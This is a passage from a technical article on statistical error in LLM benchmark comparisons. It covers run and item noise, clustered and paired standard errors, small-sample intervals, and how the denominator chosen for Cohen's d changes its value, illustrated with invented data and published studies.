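Some claims about agents also cover how a model would perform with different agent software. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated the reliability of rankings on nine agent benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems scored 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models, which should stay the same when the software changes, scored only 0.15 to 0.84. Most of the benchmarks had results from just two or three kinds of agent software, and adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would have raised the scores for model rankings by at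 most about 0.10. A claim that one model is the better agent regardless of software therefore needs an error bar that includes a third source of variation, the agent software.

### Why pooling all the answers is wrong

With five runs over 100 items, method A's standard error is 0.7 points for those items and 4.3 points for new ones. Treating the 500 answers as independent gives $\sqrt{0.2059/500}$, or 2.0 points. This is too large for the fixed set because it counts differences in question difficulty as noise, and too small for new items because it counts five answers to one question as answers to five questions.

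Zhou and colleagues measured the size of this mistake with 16 models, 99 problems, two prompts and five runs. For the typical model, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set. The underestimate for new problems grows with the number of attempts at each problem. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the pooled standard error was 2.5 points, while the correct standard error was 7.3 points.

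Mustahsan and colleagues also make this mistake in a paper on this subject. They recommend a standard error with the number of items times the number of runs in the denominator, although they split the variance correctly later in the paper.

### Items that come in groups

Much current practice goes back to Miller (2024), who brought together three standard tools from other sciences. Miller treats the items as a sample from a larger, unseen pool, adjusts the standard error when items come in groups, and compares two models by the difference in their scores on each item.

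The adjustment matters because the formula above assumes that each item is drawn independently. Reading tests often ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. The clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

$$\text{SE}^2_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(s_i-\bar{s})\Big)^2$$

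Here $s_i$ is the score on item $i$, $\bar{s}$ is the average over all items and $c$ indexes the groups. The standard error grows if deviations within a group tend to have the same sign, because they add up, but if they are unrelated they mostly cancel and the result is close to that of the ordinary formula.

Miller computed clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on real benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions translated into several languages, it raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, the standard error barely changed.

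Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect with small benchmarks drawn from GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics questions into templates and makes variants of each by changing details such as the numbers. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. When they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the grouping, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

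A textbook rule predicts most of this increase. With $m$ items per group and a correlation $\rho$ between items in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. Qiu estimated $\rho$ at 0.74 for the templates, so the standard deviation should grow by a factor of $\sqrt{1+9\times0.74}$, or 2.8. It actually grew by a factor of about 3.5, because the 100-template design drew much of a limited supply of templates, so its results varied unusually little.

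Tasks from the same software project have much less in common. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 projects, differences between projects typically explained only 3.4% of the variance in outcomes. Taking 40 tasks from two projects raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

Clustered methods fail when there are too few groups. Qiu also built intervals by resampling whole groups. These intervals covered the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and never with a single project. A benchmark drawn from one project contains no information about how much projects differ, so an estimate of that variation has to come from other data.

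### Comparing two methods item by item

The third tool matters most for a comparison of methods. If A and B attempt the same items, a hard set of items lowers both scores, and the gap may hardly move. A paired comparison uses this by taking the difference between the methods on each item and working out the standard error of the average difference. If $r$ is the correlation between the two methods' true success rates across items, then

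$$\text{SE}^2_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{item},A}+\sigma^2_{\text{item},B}-2r\,\sigma_{\text{item},A}\,\sigma_{\text{item},B}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run},A}+\sigma^2_{\text{run},B}}{K}\right)$$

The correlation reduces only the item part of the variance. Random variation between runs is independent for A and B, so their run variances add in full.

For the invented data, B's total variance is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924. Its run part is 0.025, the same as A's, which leaves 0.1674 for the items. Without pairing, the squared standard error is

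$$\frac{0.1809+0.1674+0.005+0.005}{100}=0.00358,$$

which gives a standard error of 6.0 points. The two terms of 0.005 are the run parts divided by five.

The data set lists only run totals, so we have to assume a value for the correlation. At $r=0.95$, the item part shrinks to $0.1809+0.1674-2(0.95)\sqrt{0.1809\times0.1674}=0.0177$. Adding the run parts and dividing by 100 gives 0.000277, or a standard error of 1.7 points. We also assume that the items are independent draws from one pool and that the runs are independent of each other.

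A correlation of 0.95 means that the methods are very similar. It would arise, for example, if B raised the success rate by 50 percentage points on seven items, lowered it by 50 on one and matched A on the other 92. A correlation this high is plausible for two prompts given to the same model. The standard error would be 2.8 points at a correlation of 0.8 and 4.3 points at 0.5.

| Standard error of B's lead, in points | 1 run each | 5 runs each | Unlimited runs |
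|---|---|---|---|
| These 100 items | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| New items, unpaired | 6.3 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| New items, paired, correlation 0.95 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

With five runs of each method, the paired 95% interval for new items is −0.3 to 6.3 points. B's lead is fairly secure on these 100 items, but it isn't quite statistically significant for new items, because the interval includes zero. The unpaired interval, −9 to 15 points, is too wide to be useful.

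An analyst can calculate the standard error of the difference without estimating $r$, by subtracting A's average score from B's on each item, taking the standard deviation of the 100 differences and dividing by 10. Miller also gives a shortcut that uses the two standard errors and the correlation between the observed scores. Run noise makes that correlation lower than $r$, and in this example it would be about 0.92.

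Published tables can mix the two kinds of error bar. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after extra training on about 100 tasks in each of five business settings. In banking support, its score rose from 47.9% (standard error 3.0) to 62.4% (3.4), and they report the gain as 14.5 points with a standard error of 1.2. The standard errors of the two scores include variation between tasks. The standard error of the gain is almost exactly what variation between runs alone would produce with 20 attempts per task, and the same is true in the other four settings. The gain's standard error therefore seems to apply only to these tasks, and a reader who used it for new banking tasks would be too confident about the size of the gain.

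### Pairing makes run noise matter more

Wang applied the paired calculation to every pair of models on many benchmarks, using millions of item-level results. This all-pairs method also split the noise into its two parts where models had answered each question many times. On MATH500, for example, each model had about 1,000 answers per question.

With one run per model, the paired standard error of a gap, which counts both run and item noise, was usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. On a benchmark with 500 items and scores near 50%, that is 2.2 points, so a gap needs to be about 4.4 points to pass the usual 5% test. Wang explains this with a simple model in which success rates cluster near 0 and 1, and similar models have the same success rate on each item. Run noise is then half of each model's variance, $p(1-p)$. The item noise cancels in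 the comparison, and the two models' run noise adds up to $p(1-p)$.

Combining pairing with repeated runs can make error bars much smaller. The table gives Wang's rounded figures for two typical models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, at about 50% accuracy.

| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 12 points |
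| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing and repeated runs each help somewhat on their own, but together they reduce the smallest detectable gap to a third or less of its original size. Pairing removes most of the item noise, and repeated runs can remove the run noise, which is the larger part of what remains. On MATH500, item noise in paired comparisons was typically less than half as large as run noise.

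The difference was even larger for two training methods applied to the same starting model and tested on SWE-bench Verified, where item noise was about a sixth of run noise. With one prediction per task, the gap between the methods was 1.7 standard errors in a paired analysis. Averaging over five successive versions of each model raised it to 3.5, close to the value expected from the split between item and run noise.

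Wang found that run noise was larger than item noise in most paired comparisons at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. At a temperature of 0.2 on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, item noise was larger, although total noise stayed about the same. All the results come from right-or-wrong scoring, and none adjust for grouped items.

With only a few runs, two equally good methods will seem to differ on many items through luck alone, and a simple calculation that splits the total into run noise and item noise counts that luck as item noise. In a test with five answers per question on MATH500, the uncorrected estimate of item noise was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Subtracting the expected contribution of run noise fixes this. The correction is needed only to separate the two parts, since the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences already gives the right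 total.

### A ceiling on what repetition can buy

Zhou and colleagues came to a much less hopeful conclusion about repeated runs. They worked out the largest factor by which repetition could reduce the variance of a model's score, which follows from comparing one run with infinitely many:

$$\frac{\text{variance with one run}}{\text{variance with unlimited runs}}=1+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}$$

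For the median model, adding more runs could reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1.34. The width of an interval depends on the square root of the variance, so even unlimited runs would narrow it by only 14%. For the model with the noisiest answers, they would narrow it by 23%. More runs help so little because about 80% of the problems came out the same way in all five runs.

Other benchmarks show more variation between runs. In *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), ten small models searched for 95 known security flaws, with four passes under each of two conditions. The paper's figures imply that the result changed between passes in about a third of the combinations of model, flaw and condition.

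The findings of Wang and of Zhou and colleagues are compatible, because the ceiling applies to single scores. All the item noise remains in a single score however often the model runs, but much of it cancels in a paired comparison. If two models have the same split of variance and run once each, run noise accounts for most of the noise in their paired comparison when $r$ is greater than $1-\sigma^2_{\text{run}}/\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$. With the median figures from the LeetCode study, that threshold is about 0.66, a correlation that two versions of one model could easily reach. In the invented data, unlimited runs would reduce the unpaired standard error by only 6%, from 6.3 points to 5.9, but would halve the paired one, from 2.6 to 1.3.

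Temperature probably explains part of the contrast too. The LeetCode study used a temperature of 0.3 for most models and warns that the ceiling would be different at the higher temperatures common in other work.

Pairing still left most neighbouring models in that study unresolved, however. Zhou and colleagues ranked the 16 models and compared each with the next one down, using five runs and resampling the same problems for both. In 12 of the 15 comparisons, they could not tell at the 95% level which model was better. The top three were among those they could not separate, and GPT-4.1 had only a 57% chance of being ahead of GPT-4.1-mini. With 99 problems, the remaining noise was larger than most gaps between neighbours. Models from different companies may also fail on different problems, which leaves more item noise after pairing than a comparison of two prompts would. An unresolved pair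 may still differ by a useful amount, and the main way to find out would be to test them on more problems.

Even where repetition adds little precision, a second or third run shows how much of the variance is run noise, which a single run cannot show. Zhou and colleagues consider this the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark, but they also give a cost formula under which more runs are worthwhile when new problems are expensive.

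### Small benchmarks need different intervals

The rule "estimate ± 1.96 standard errors" relies on the central limit theorem, according to which averages of many independent values have a roughly bell-shaped distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the rule on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 items, where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer items. The bootstrap, often seen as a safe alternative, also performed poorly.

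The rule fails most visibly near 0% and 100%. If a model solves 20 items out of 20, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, gives roughly 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either that or a Bayesian interval, which assumes at first that all accuracies are equally likely and then updates on the results. In their tests, both had close to the right coverage for a single model on independent items, but only Bayesian methods did well for grouped items and paired comparisons on small benchmarks.

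The choice between the normal and Wilson intervals hardly matters for one run of method A with 71 correct answers out of 100, where the normal interval is 62% to 80% and the Wilson interval is 61% to 79%. An interval with 92.5% coverage misses the true value 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, which is a much smaller error than leaving out item noise. But with 20 or 30 items, or scores close to 0% or 100%, the normal interval can be badly misleading. The Wilson formula also needs a single right-or-wrong result per item, so it doesn't suit averages over several runs.

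### When runs vary more than expected

Dividing the run part by $K$ assumes that repeated attempts at an item are independent and have the same chance of success, so the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, report that repeated evaluations often vary more than this, especially with agents. Their initial model assumed that an agent's chance of solving a task depends only on the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. Allowing extra variation around that chance markedly improved the fit on both AIME 2025 and Toolathlon, a test of tool use. The ranking of agents hardly changed, but the standard approaches substantially understated the uncertainty.

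Such extra variation could come from two sources. An agent may be better or worse at particular tasks than its general ability and the task's difficulty would predict. This is a form of item noise, which a paired comparison already counts because it appears in the item-by-item differences. Alternatively, attempts in the same session may share conditions, such as a slow server or a broken tool, in which case five runs carry less information than five independent ones. If the outcomes of two attempts at an item have a correlation of 0.1 beyond what the item's difficulty explains, five runs reduce the run part to 28% of its original size instead of 20%.

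An evaluator can check whether something moves many items' scores up or down together within a run by estimating run noise in two ways, from the spread of whole-run scores and from the variation within items. If the first estimate is clearly larger, there is probably such a shared effect. With only a few runs, the first estimate is very imprecise, so the check will detect only large effects. It will also miss anything that affects every run alike, such as a fault that lasts all day, unless the runs are spread over different days or machines.

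## What does Cohen's d measure, and why does its value depend on the standard deviation chosen?

Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation. It expresses the difference in standard deviations, which lets researchers compare results from different scales. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013), a guide for psychologists, gives the example of two studies, one using a 7-point scale and the other a 9-point scale. A one-point difference doesn't mean the same thing in both, but a difference of half a standard deviation is roughly comparable.

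In psychology, the standard deviation usually describes the spread among people, since each person contributes a score. Benchmark comparisons have no such default, because scores vary between runs, between items and between retrained models, and each kind of variation has its own standard deviation. In the invented data set, method B's 3-point lead over method A gives a d of 1.90 with one choice of standard deviation and 0.07 with another.

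### Calculating d from whole runs

For two independent groups of observations, Lakens gives the formula

$$d_s=\frac{\bar{x}_B-\bar{x}_A}{s_p},\qquad s_p=\sqrt{\frac{(n_A-1)s_A^2+(n_B-1)s_B^2}{n_A+n_B-2}},$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of observations and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two SDs. The denominator, $s_p$, is the pooled SD, a weighted combination of the two. If each observation is the score of a whole run, both methods have five observations and an SD of 1.58 points. The pooled SD is then also 1.58, and the run-level d is 3/1.58 = 1.90.

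In small samples d is too large on average, because its denominator is only an estimate. An SD that comes out 30% too low raises d by 43%, while one that comes out 30% too high lowers it by only 23%. Hedges' g corrects for this:

$$g=d_s\left(1-\frac{3}{4(n_A+n_B)-9}\right).$$

With five runs each, the factor is 0.90, so g is 1.71. The factor would be 0.80 with three runs each and 0.96 with ten.

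Even after this correction, the estimate is very uncertain. A common approximation for the standard error, which Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, also use, is

$$\text{SE}_d=\sqrt{\frac{n_A+n_B}{n_A n_B}+\frac{d^2}{2(n_A+n_B)}}.$$

The first term comes from uncertainty about the gap and the second from uncertainty about the SD. The two terms are 0.40 and 0.18 here, so the standard error is 0.76 and a rough 95% interval for d runs from 0.4 to 3.4. An exact calculation using the noncentral t distribution gives 0.3 to 3.4. Five runs per method are enough to show that B is ahead on these items, but the estimate of d is very imprecise.

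### The same gap from single answers

Now suppose each observation is a single answer, scored 0 or 1. The variances calculated earlier for single answers are 0.206 for method A and 0.192 for method B. The pooled SD is the square root of their average, or 0.446, and the item-level d is

$$d=\frac{0.03}{0.446}=0.07.$$

In his 1988 textbook, *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences*, Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Later authors added more labels. In *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) list values from 0.01 to 0.2 as "very small" and from 1.2 to 2.0 as "very large". On that scale, the effect of switching from A to B is very large or very small, depending on which standard deviation is used.

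Both values are correct, but they measure different things. Lakens describes a statistic that makes this easier to see, the probability that a random observation from one group is higher than a random observation from the other. For bell-shaped data, it depends only on d, and a d of 1.90 corresponds to 91%. In the invented data, B wins 92% of the 25 possible pairings of one run of A with one run of B, counting ties as half a win. If each observation is instead a single answer, with the items for A and B chosen separately, B wins only 51.5% of the time, counting ties the same way.

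The run-level d measures how easily one can tell the methods apart by their total scores on this benchmark. The item-level d measures the difference between methods relative to the variation from everything else that affects whether an answer is right, which here is mostly item difficulty.

Cohen's labels correspond to very different gaps under the two definitions. The item-level column below assumes right-or-wrong scoring and two methods whose average scores are equally far from 50%, one above and one below.

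| Cohen's label | d | Gap at run level, with an SD of 1.58 points | Gap at item level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 0.3 points | 10 points |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.8 points | 24 points |
| Large | 0.8 | 1.3 points | 37 points |

A gain of 1.3 points counts as "large" in one column, while a gain of 20 points is below "medium" in the other. Cohen was cautious about these labels. According to Lakens, who cites the 1988 book, the only reason to use them is that a finding is too novel to compare with related results. Lakens also calls the cut-offs arbitrary and notes that an intervention with a d of 0.1 could matter greatly if it reliably reduced suicides.

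### Why run-level d grows with the length of the benchmark

Adding items makes a run's score steadier without making the better method any better. Write $\Delta$ for the gap, with scores as fractions. If outcomes are independent, the SD of a run score over $n$ items is $\sigma_{\text{run}}/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ is the run part of the variance from the earlier split, so

$$d_{\text{run}}=\frac{\Delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma_{\text{run}}}.$$

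In the invented data, $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ is 0.025. The table shows what would happen with more or fewer items of the same kind.

| Items | Gap | SD of run scores | Run-level d | Item-level d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 points | 3.2 points | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| 400 | 3 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.16 | 19 | 0.07 |

Quadrupling the number of benchmark items doubles the run-level d. Two teams could measure the same 3-point improvement and report d values of 1.9 and 19 only because one team's benchmark had 100 times as many items.

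Real results can produce values of this size. In the agent experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, switching DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent to temperature 0 lowered the score by 11 points, and the SD between runs was 1.0 point at both temperatures, so the run-level d is 11. Dividing instead by the SD of single right-or-wrong results, about 43 points, gives a d of 0.25.

Retraining with a different seed, however, can shift scores on many items together, as it did in the Greek-reasoning models, and adding items doesn't average that shift away. As the benchmark gets longer, a run-level d over training seeds therefore levels off at a value that depends on how much the trained models really differ.

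Reducing the noise in any other way also raises the run-level d. *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026), which compares two robot mapping methods, reports d values from 4.6 to 14.9. The paper attributes them to very small SDs, between 0.0001 and 0.012, and not to large differences between the methods. It also notes that Cohen's labels come from studies of people, who vary a great deal, whereas a controlled simulation can have almost no variation. If repeated runs give identical scores, the SD is zero and any difference between the methods makes d infinite.

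### What repeated runs give in a published table

Scores from a study of cell-type labelling show how much a varying denominator can distort comparisons between data sets. In *MAT-Cell*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) had several LLM agents debate which type of cell a pattern of gene activity came from, and compared this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which one model reasons in writing before answering. The table uses the scores for both methods with the same model, Qwen3-30B. The ± figures are SDs, apparently over repeated runs. The run-level d is calculated from these SDs and assumes that both methods had the same number of runs.

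| Data set | Chain of thought | MAT-Cell | Gap in points | Run-level d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBMC3K (blood) | 57.5 ± 2.5 | 80.0 ± 2.8 | 22.5 | 8.5 |
| Liver | 78.1 ± 4.4 | 81.1 ± 4.8 | 3.0 | 0.65 |
| Retina | 55.0 ± 17.8 | 63.2 ± 1.9 | 8.2 | 0.65 |
| Brain | 57.7 ± 2.5 | 71.9 ± 6.2 | 14.2 | 3.0 |
| Heart | 45.8 ± 4.3 | 81.3 ± 3.8 | 35.5 | 8.7 |

The gain on retina cells is almost three times the gain on liver cells, but d is the same. The gain on heart cells is 13 points larger than the gain on blood cells, but d is nearly the same. Ranking the five improvements by d would therefore reflect the spread of the scores as much as the size of the gains.

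The effect size for the retina result also depends on which condition's SD is used. The debate system's scores varied far less than the chain-of-thought scores, and a pooled SD hides this difference. When a treatment may change the spread as well as the mean, Lakens recommends Glass's Δ, which divides the mean difference by the SD of only one condition, usually the baseline. The value is 0.46 with the chain-of-thought SD and 4.3 with the MAT-Cell SD. Steadier scores may be a real benefit of the new method, but a single d doesn't distinguish that benefit from higher accuracy.

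Some other entries in the same table have an SD of 0.0. On the blood data, GPT-4o with chain of thought scored 68.8 ± 0.0 and Gemini 3 with MAT-Cell scored 75.0 ± 0.0. The d between those two results is infinite if the SDs are exactly zero, and very large but impossible to calculate from the table if they were rounded to zero.

### Paired versions of d

For a paired comparison, the effect size $d_z$ divides the average item-by-item difference by the SD of those differences. Another version, $d_{av}$, keeps the same numerator but divides by the average of the two methods' own SDs:

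$$d_z=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{diff}}},\qquad d_{av}=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{diff}}}{(s_A+s_B)/2}.$$

If the two SDs are equal and the paired scores have a correlation of $r$, then $d_z=d_{av}/\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. The two effect sizes are equal when $r=0.5$. Above that, $d_z$ is larger than $d_{av}$, and it grows without limit as $r$ approaches 1.

Lakens illustrates the difference with ten invented ratings for each of two films, averaging 8.7 and 7.7. The same ratings give a $d_s$ of 1.13 if 20 people each rated one film, and a $d_z$ of 1.50 if ten people rated both, in which case the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.73.

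Statisticians disagree about which version of Cohen's d measures the size of an effect. Lakens cites Dunlap and colleagues, who argue that the correlation between paired measurements makes an effect easier to detect but no bigger, so $d_z$ overestimates it. Others defend $d_z$ because differences between people are irrelevant when the question is how each person changes. Lakens generally recommends reporting $d_{av}$ or a similar version but considers $d_z$ defensible in some cases. In benchmark comparisons, $d_{av}$ suits a researcher comparing an improvement with others in the literature, while $d_z$ suits one who wants to know how consistently a change helps from item to item.

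Calculating the paired value for the invented data requires an assumption about how strongly the methods' true success rates correlate across items. If the correlation is 0.95, as in the earlier paired comparison, the differences between five-run averages have an SD of 0.166, and $d_z$ is 0.03/0.166 = 0.18. Averaging over more runs increases $d_z$ because it reduces the run noise in each item's difference. The value would be 0.12 with one run per method and 0.23 with unlimited runs.

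The usual approximation for the standard error of $d_z$ with $n$ pairs, which *Equivalence and Divergence* gives along with an exact alternative, is

$$\text{SE}_{d_z}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{d_z^2}{2(n-1)}}.$$

With 100 items the standard error is 0.10, so the 95% interval is about −0.02 to 0.38. It barely includes zero, as did the interval for the gap in points.

Pairing requires a real link between the two scores. In the invented data, run 1 of A and run 1 of B share only their number. Matching the runs in the order listed gives differences of 3, 3, 3, 5 and 1 points, so $d_z$ is 2.1. Matching them in order from lowest to highest score gives a difference of exactly 3 every time, which makes $d_z$ infinite. Matching the lowest A score with the highest B score, the next lowest with the next highest, and so on gives 0.95. Shared training seeds might justify pairing by run if they give both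 methods the same data order.

### When a small d is still a clear difference

A gap can be small compared with the spread between runs and still be well established. In *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026), researchers trained small image-recognition models with three seeds on each of ten data splits. One difference between two training methods was −0.445 percentage points, a third of the pooled SD between runs. Of 60 pairs of runs with the same method and data split, 50 differed by more than 0.445 points. The confidence interval for the difference between methods nevertheless excluded zero, because the researchers averaged over seeds and compared the methods on the same splits.

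If that was an ordinary 95% t interval over ten pairs, the absolute value of $d_z$ must have been above 0.71, more than twice the run-level value of 0.33. A second difference in the study was 0.312 points, or 0.26 of the run-to-run SD, and its interval included zero. The two run-level values are so close that a reader couldn't use them to tell which result was clearer.

Aoki and colleagues found a similar contrast in an LLM experiment. To test whether a model could change its internal state without changing its words, they asked models to repeat a fixed sentence while trying to raise a score secretly calculated from their internal activity. They ran each sentence in one session under each of two scoring rules, then compared the final internal measurements.

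Their d divides the difference in means by the pooled SD over about 250 sentences. The models always took the most likely token, so this SD mostly reflects differences between sentences rather than run-to-run noise. Of 120 tests, 45 gave a significant result in the expected direction, but all the effect sizes were below 0.5. These findings are compatible because the significance tests paired the results by sentence, while d did not. Their standard-error formula for d assumes independent groups, so the intervals around their effect sizes are probably too wide if the paired measurements are positively correlated.

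### Cohen's h for percentages

Percentages have an effect size of their own, which needs no estimate of the SD. Cohen's h first transforms each proportion and then takes the difference:

$$h=2\arcsin\sqrt{p_B}-2\arcsin\sqrt{p_A}.$$

After the transformation, a proportion based on $n$ independent observations has a variance of about $1/n$, whatever the proportion is. The standard error of h is therefore roughly $\sqrt{1/n_A+1/n_B}$. For methods A and B, h is 0.07, the same as the item-level d to two decimals. If each method were run once on its own separately drawn set of 100 items, the standard error of h would be 0.14.

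The same gap in points gives a larger h near 0% or 100%, because changes there are easier to detect. B's rise from 71% to 74% has an h of 0.07, but a rise from 95% to 98% has an h of 0.17. Ackerman and colleagues calculate that a fall from 100% to 80% is more than twice as detectable as one from 80% to 60%. A score that started at 80% would have to fall to about 36% to match the fall from 100% to 80%.

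Ackerman and colleagues use Cohen's h to measure how much an LLM's accuracy changes when someone rewords a question or adds a typing error. They prefer h partly because it still works when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, whereas d can then be undefined or infinite. The value of h never exceeds π (about 3.14). The choice of denominator is less of a problem for h than for d, but h still treats each answer as an observation. An analyst who pools five runs on the same 100 items and enters 500 answers per method gets a standard error of 0.06 instead of 0.14.

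The same mistake affects the standard error of d. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) avoids it by summarising each independent run as one number and calculating statistics from those numbers. For LLM benchmarks, this gives a run-level d, which applies only to the items tested.

### When the models are the sample

In a third approach, each observation is a model. *EQUATOR* (Bernard, Das and colleagues, 2025) tested an automatic grader that gives each answer either full marks or none. It compared the grader's scores for nine models with existing human-graded scores, based on 300 answers per model. The automatic grader's scores were 20.38 points lower on average. The nine differences had an SD of 7.16, so the paper calculated d = 20.38/7.16 = 2.85 and called the effect very large.

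This is a $d_z$ with nine observations, one for each model. It shows that the new grader was harsher on every model by fairly similar amounts, but it doesn't compare the drop with the variation between answers. Dividing each model's drop by the SD that Bernard and colleagues list for the 300 answers (about 32 to 49 points) gives d values from 0.3 to 0.9, with an average of about 0.5. Dividing the average drop by the spread of the nine models' scores, as $d_{av}$ does, gives 2.3.

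The grader's effect is substantial whatever the value of d, since a 20-point drop would change how readers interpret the scores. But the d of 2.85 can be compared with a d from another benchmark paper only if that paper also used models as its observations. The value also depends on which models the researchers happened to include.

In their other experiment, the two models with the largest score drops made d smaller. The new grader lowered scores by an average of 11.6 points across 13 models, and d was 1.07. o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 37 and 30 points, while most of the others lost less than 11. Leaving those two out would reduce the average drop to 7.7 points but raise d to about 1.5, because the remaining drops vary less.

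### A reported d of 10.98

Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, report a d of 10.98 for adding two worked examples to a prompt. They asked models to sort 200 news articles into four categories and measured F1 for each category, which combines the share of the category's articles that the model finds with how often the model is right when it names that category. Llama 3.1 8B's average F1 over the four categories rose from 0.525 without examples to 0.866 with two.

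According to their formula, the denominator is the pooled SD of the scores on single articles. That SD can be estimated by treating F1 as if it were the share of correct answers:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.525\times0.475+0.866\times0.134}{2}}=0.43,\qquad d\approx\frac{0.341}{0.43}=0.80.$$

Dividing by a standard error instead gives a value close to the published one. With 200 articles, the standard error is about $0.43/\sqrt{200}=0.030$, and 0.341/0.030 is about 11. The same calculation also gives values close to the published ones for the two other models with a reported improvement.

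| Model | F1 without examples | F1 with best number of examples | Reported d | Gap divided by SD of single answers | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.866 | 10.98 | 0.80 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.897 | 2.14 | 0.16 | 2.2 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.922 | 1.70 | 0.12 | 1.7 |

The reported p-values also suggest that the d of 1.70 was computed with a standard error instead of an item-level standard deviation. With 200 articles per condition, an item-level d of 1.70 would put the gap about 17 standard errors from zero in an unpaired test, but Dwivedi and Soni report p = 0.23 for that comparison. If 1.70 is instead the gap divided by the standard error of one condition's score, the gap is 1.70/√2 = 1.2 standard errors of the difference, which corresponds to p = 0.23. For GPT-4o-mini, the same calculation gives p = 0.13, and the reported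 value is 0.12.

Dwivedi and Soni caution against reading the 10.98 as a precise measurement. Their own explanation for its size is that the means are far apart and that the variance is near zero without examples, where they say the model failed very consistently. But a model that is right about half the time has close to the greatest possible variance in right-or-wrong scores. A d of 10.98 requires a pooled SD as small as 0.031, and for that, accuracy in both conditions would have to be within about 0.2 percentage points of either 0% or 100%.

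F1 is not accuracy, so the recalculated values are approximate. The match is also looser for two declines for which Dwivedi and Soni report effect sizes of 8.1 and 5.3. Dividing by the standard error gives about 9.7 and 6.4, which is still much closer than the 0.7 and 0.5 from dividing by the SD of single answers. One possible explanation is that the software used the SD of the bootstrap scores (the F1 values from repeatedly resampled articles), which estimates the standard error.

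The improvement for Llama 3.1 8B is still real and large, at 34 F1 points with confidence intervals far apart. But a ratio with a standard error in the denominator grows with the amount of data, as a test statistic does. The same improvement on 800 articles would give a "d" of about 22. In the invented data, dividing B's lead by the standard error of one method's mean would give 4.2 instead of the run-level d of 1.90.

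### Stating the denominator and the unit

Bähni (2025), in *A Bayesian Approach to Estimating Effect Sizes in Educational Research*, complains that researchers call an effect size Cohen's d however they calculated it, and asks them to add a subscript and print the exact formula. That would separate $d_s$ from $d_z$, but it isn't enough for benchmarks, because the same formula gives different values depending on whether an observation is a run or an answer. For methods A and B, $d_s$ is 1.90 when calculated over runs and 0.07 when calculated over answers.

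Readers therefore cannot interpret a d without knowing its denominator and its unit of analysis. The unit can be something other than a run or an answer, as long as it fits the question. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured vocabulary variety in test passages written by three LLMs. They used d to compare the models' distributions over passages, so the relevant spread is between passages. The values ranged from 0.08 to 0.19 in English, but from 0.66 to 1.49 in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. A reader can interpret 1.49 as a difference of about one and a half SDs between typical passages from two models. It does not measure how much either model's average would change if the researchers generated the passages again.

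A full statement of method B's lead would be "$d_s$ = 1.90, using the pooled SD of whole-run scores (1.58 points), five runs per method, 100 items". Readers can multiply 1.90 by 1.58 to recover the 3-point gap, and they need the number of items because this d should not be compared with one from a longer benchmark.

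## Are standardised effect sizes worth reporting for benchmark comparisons?

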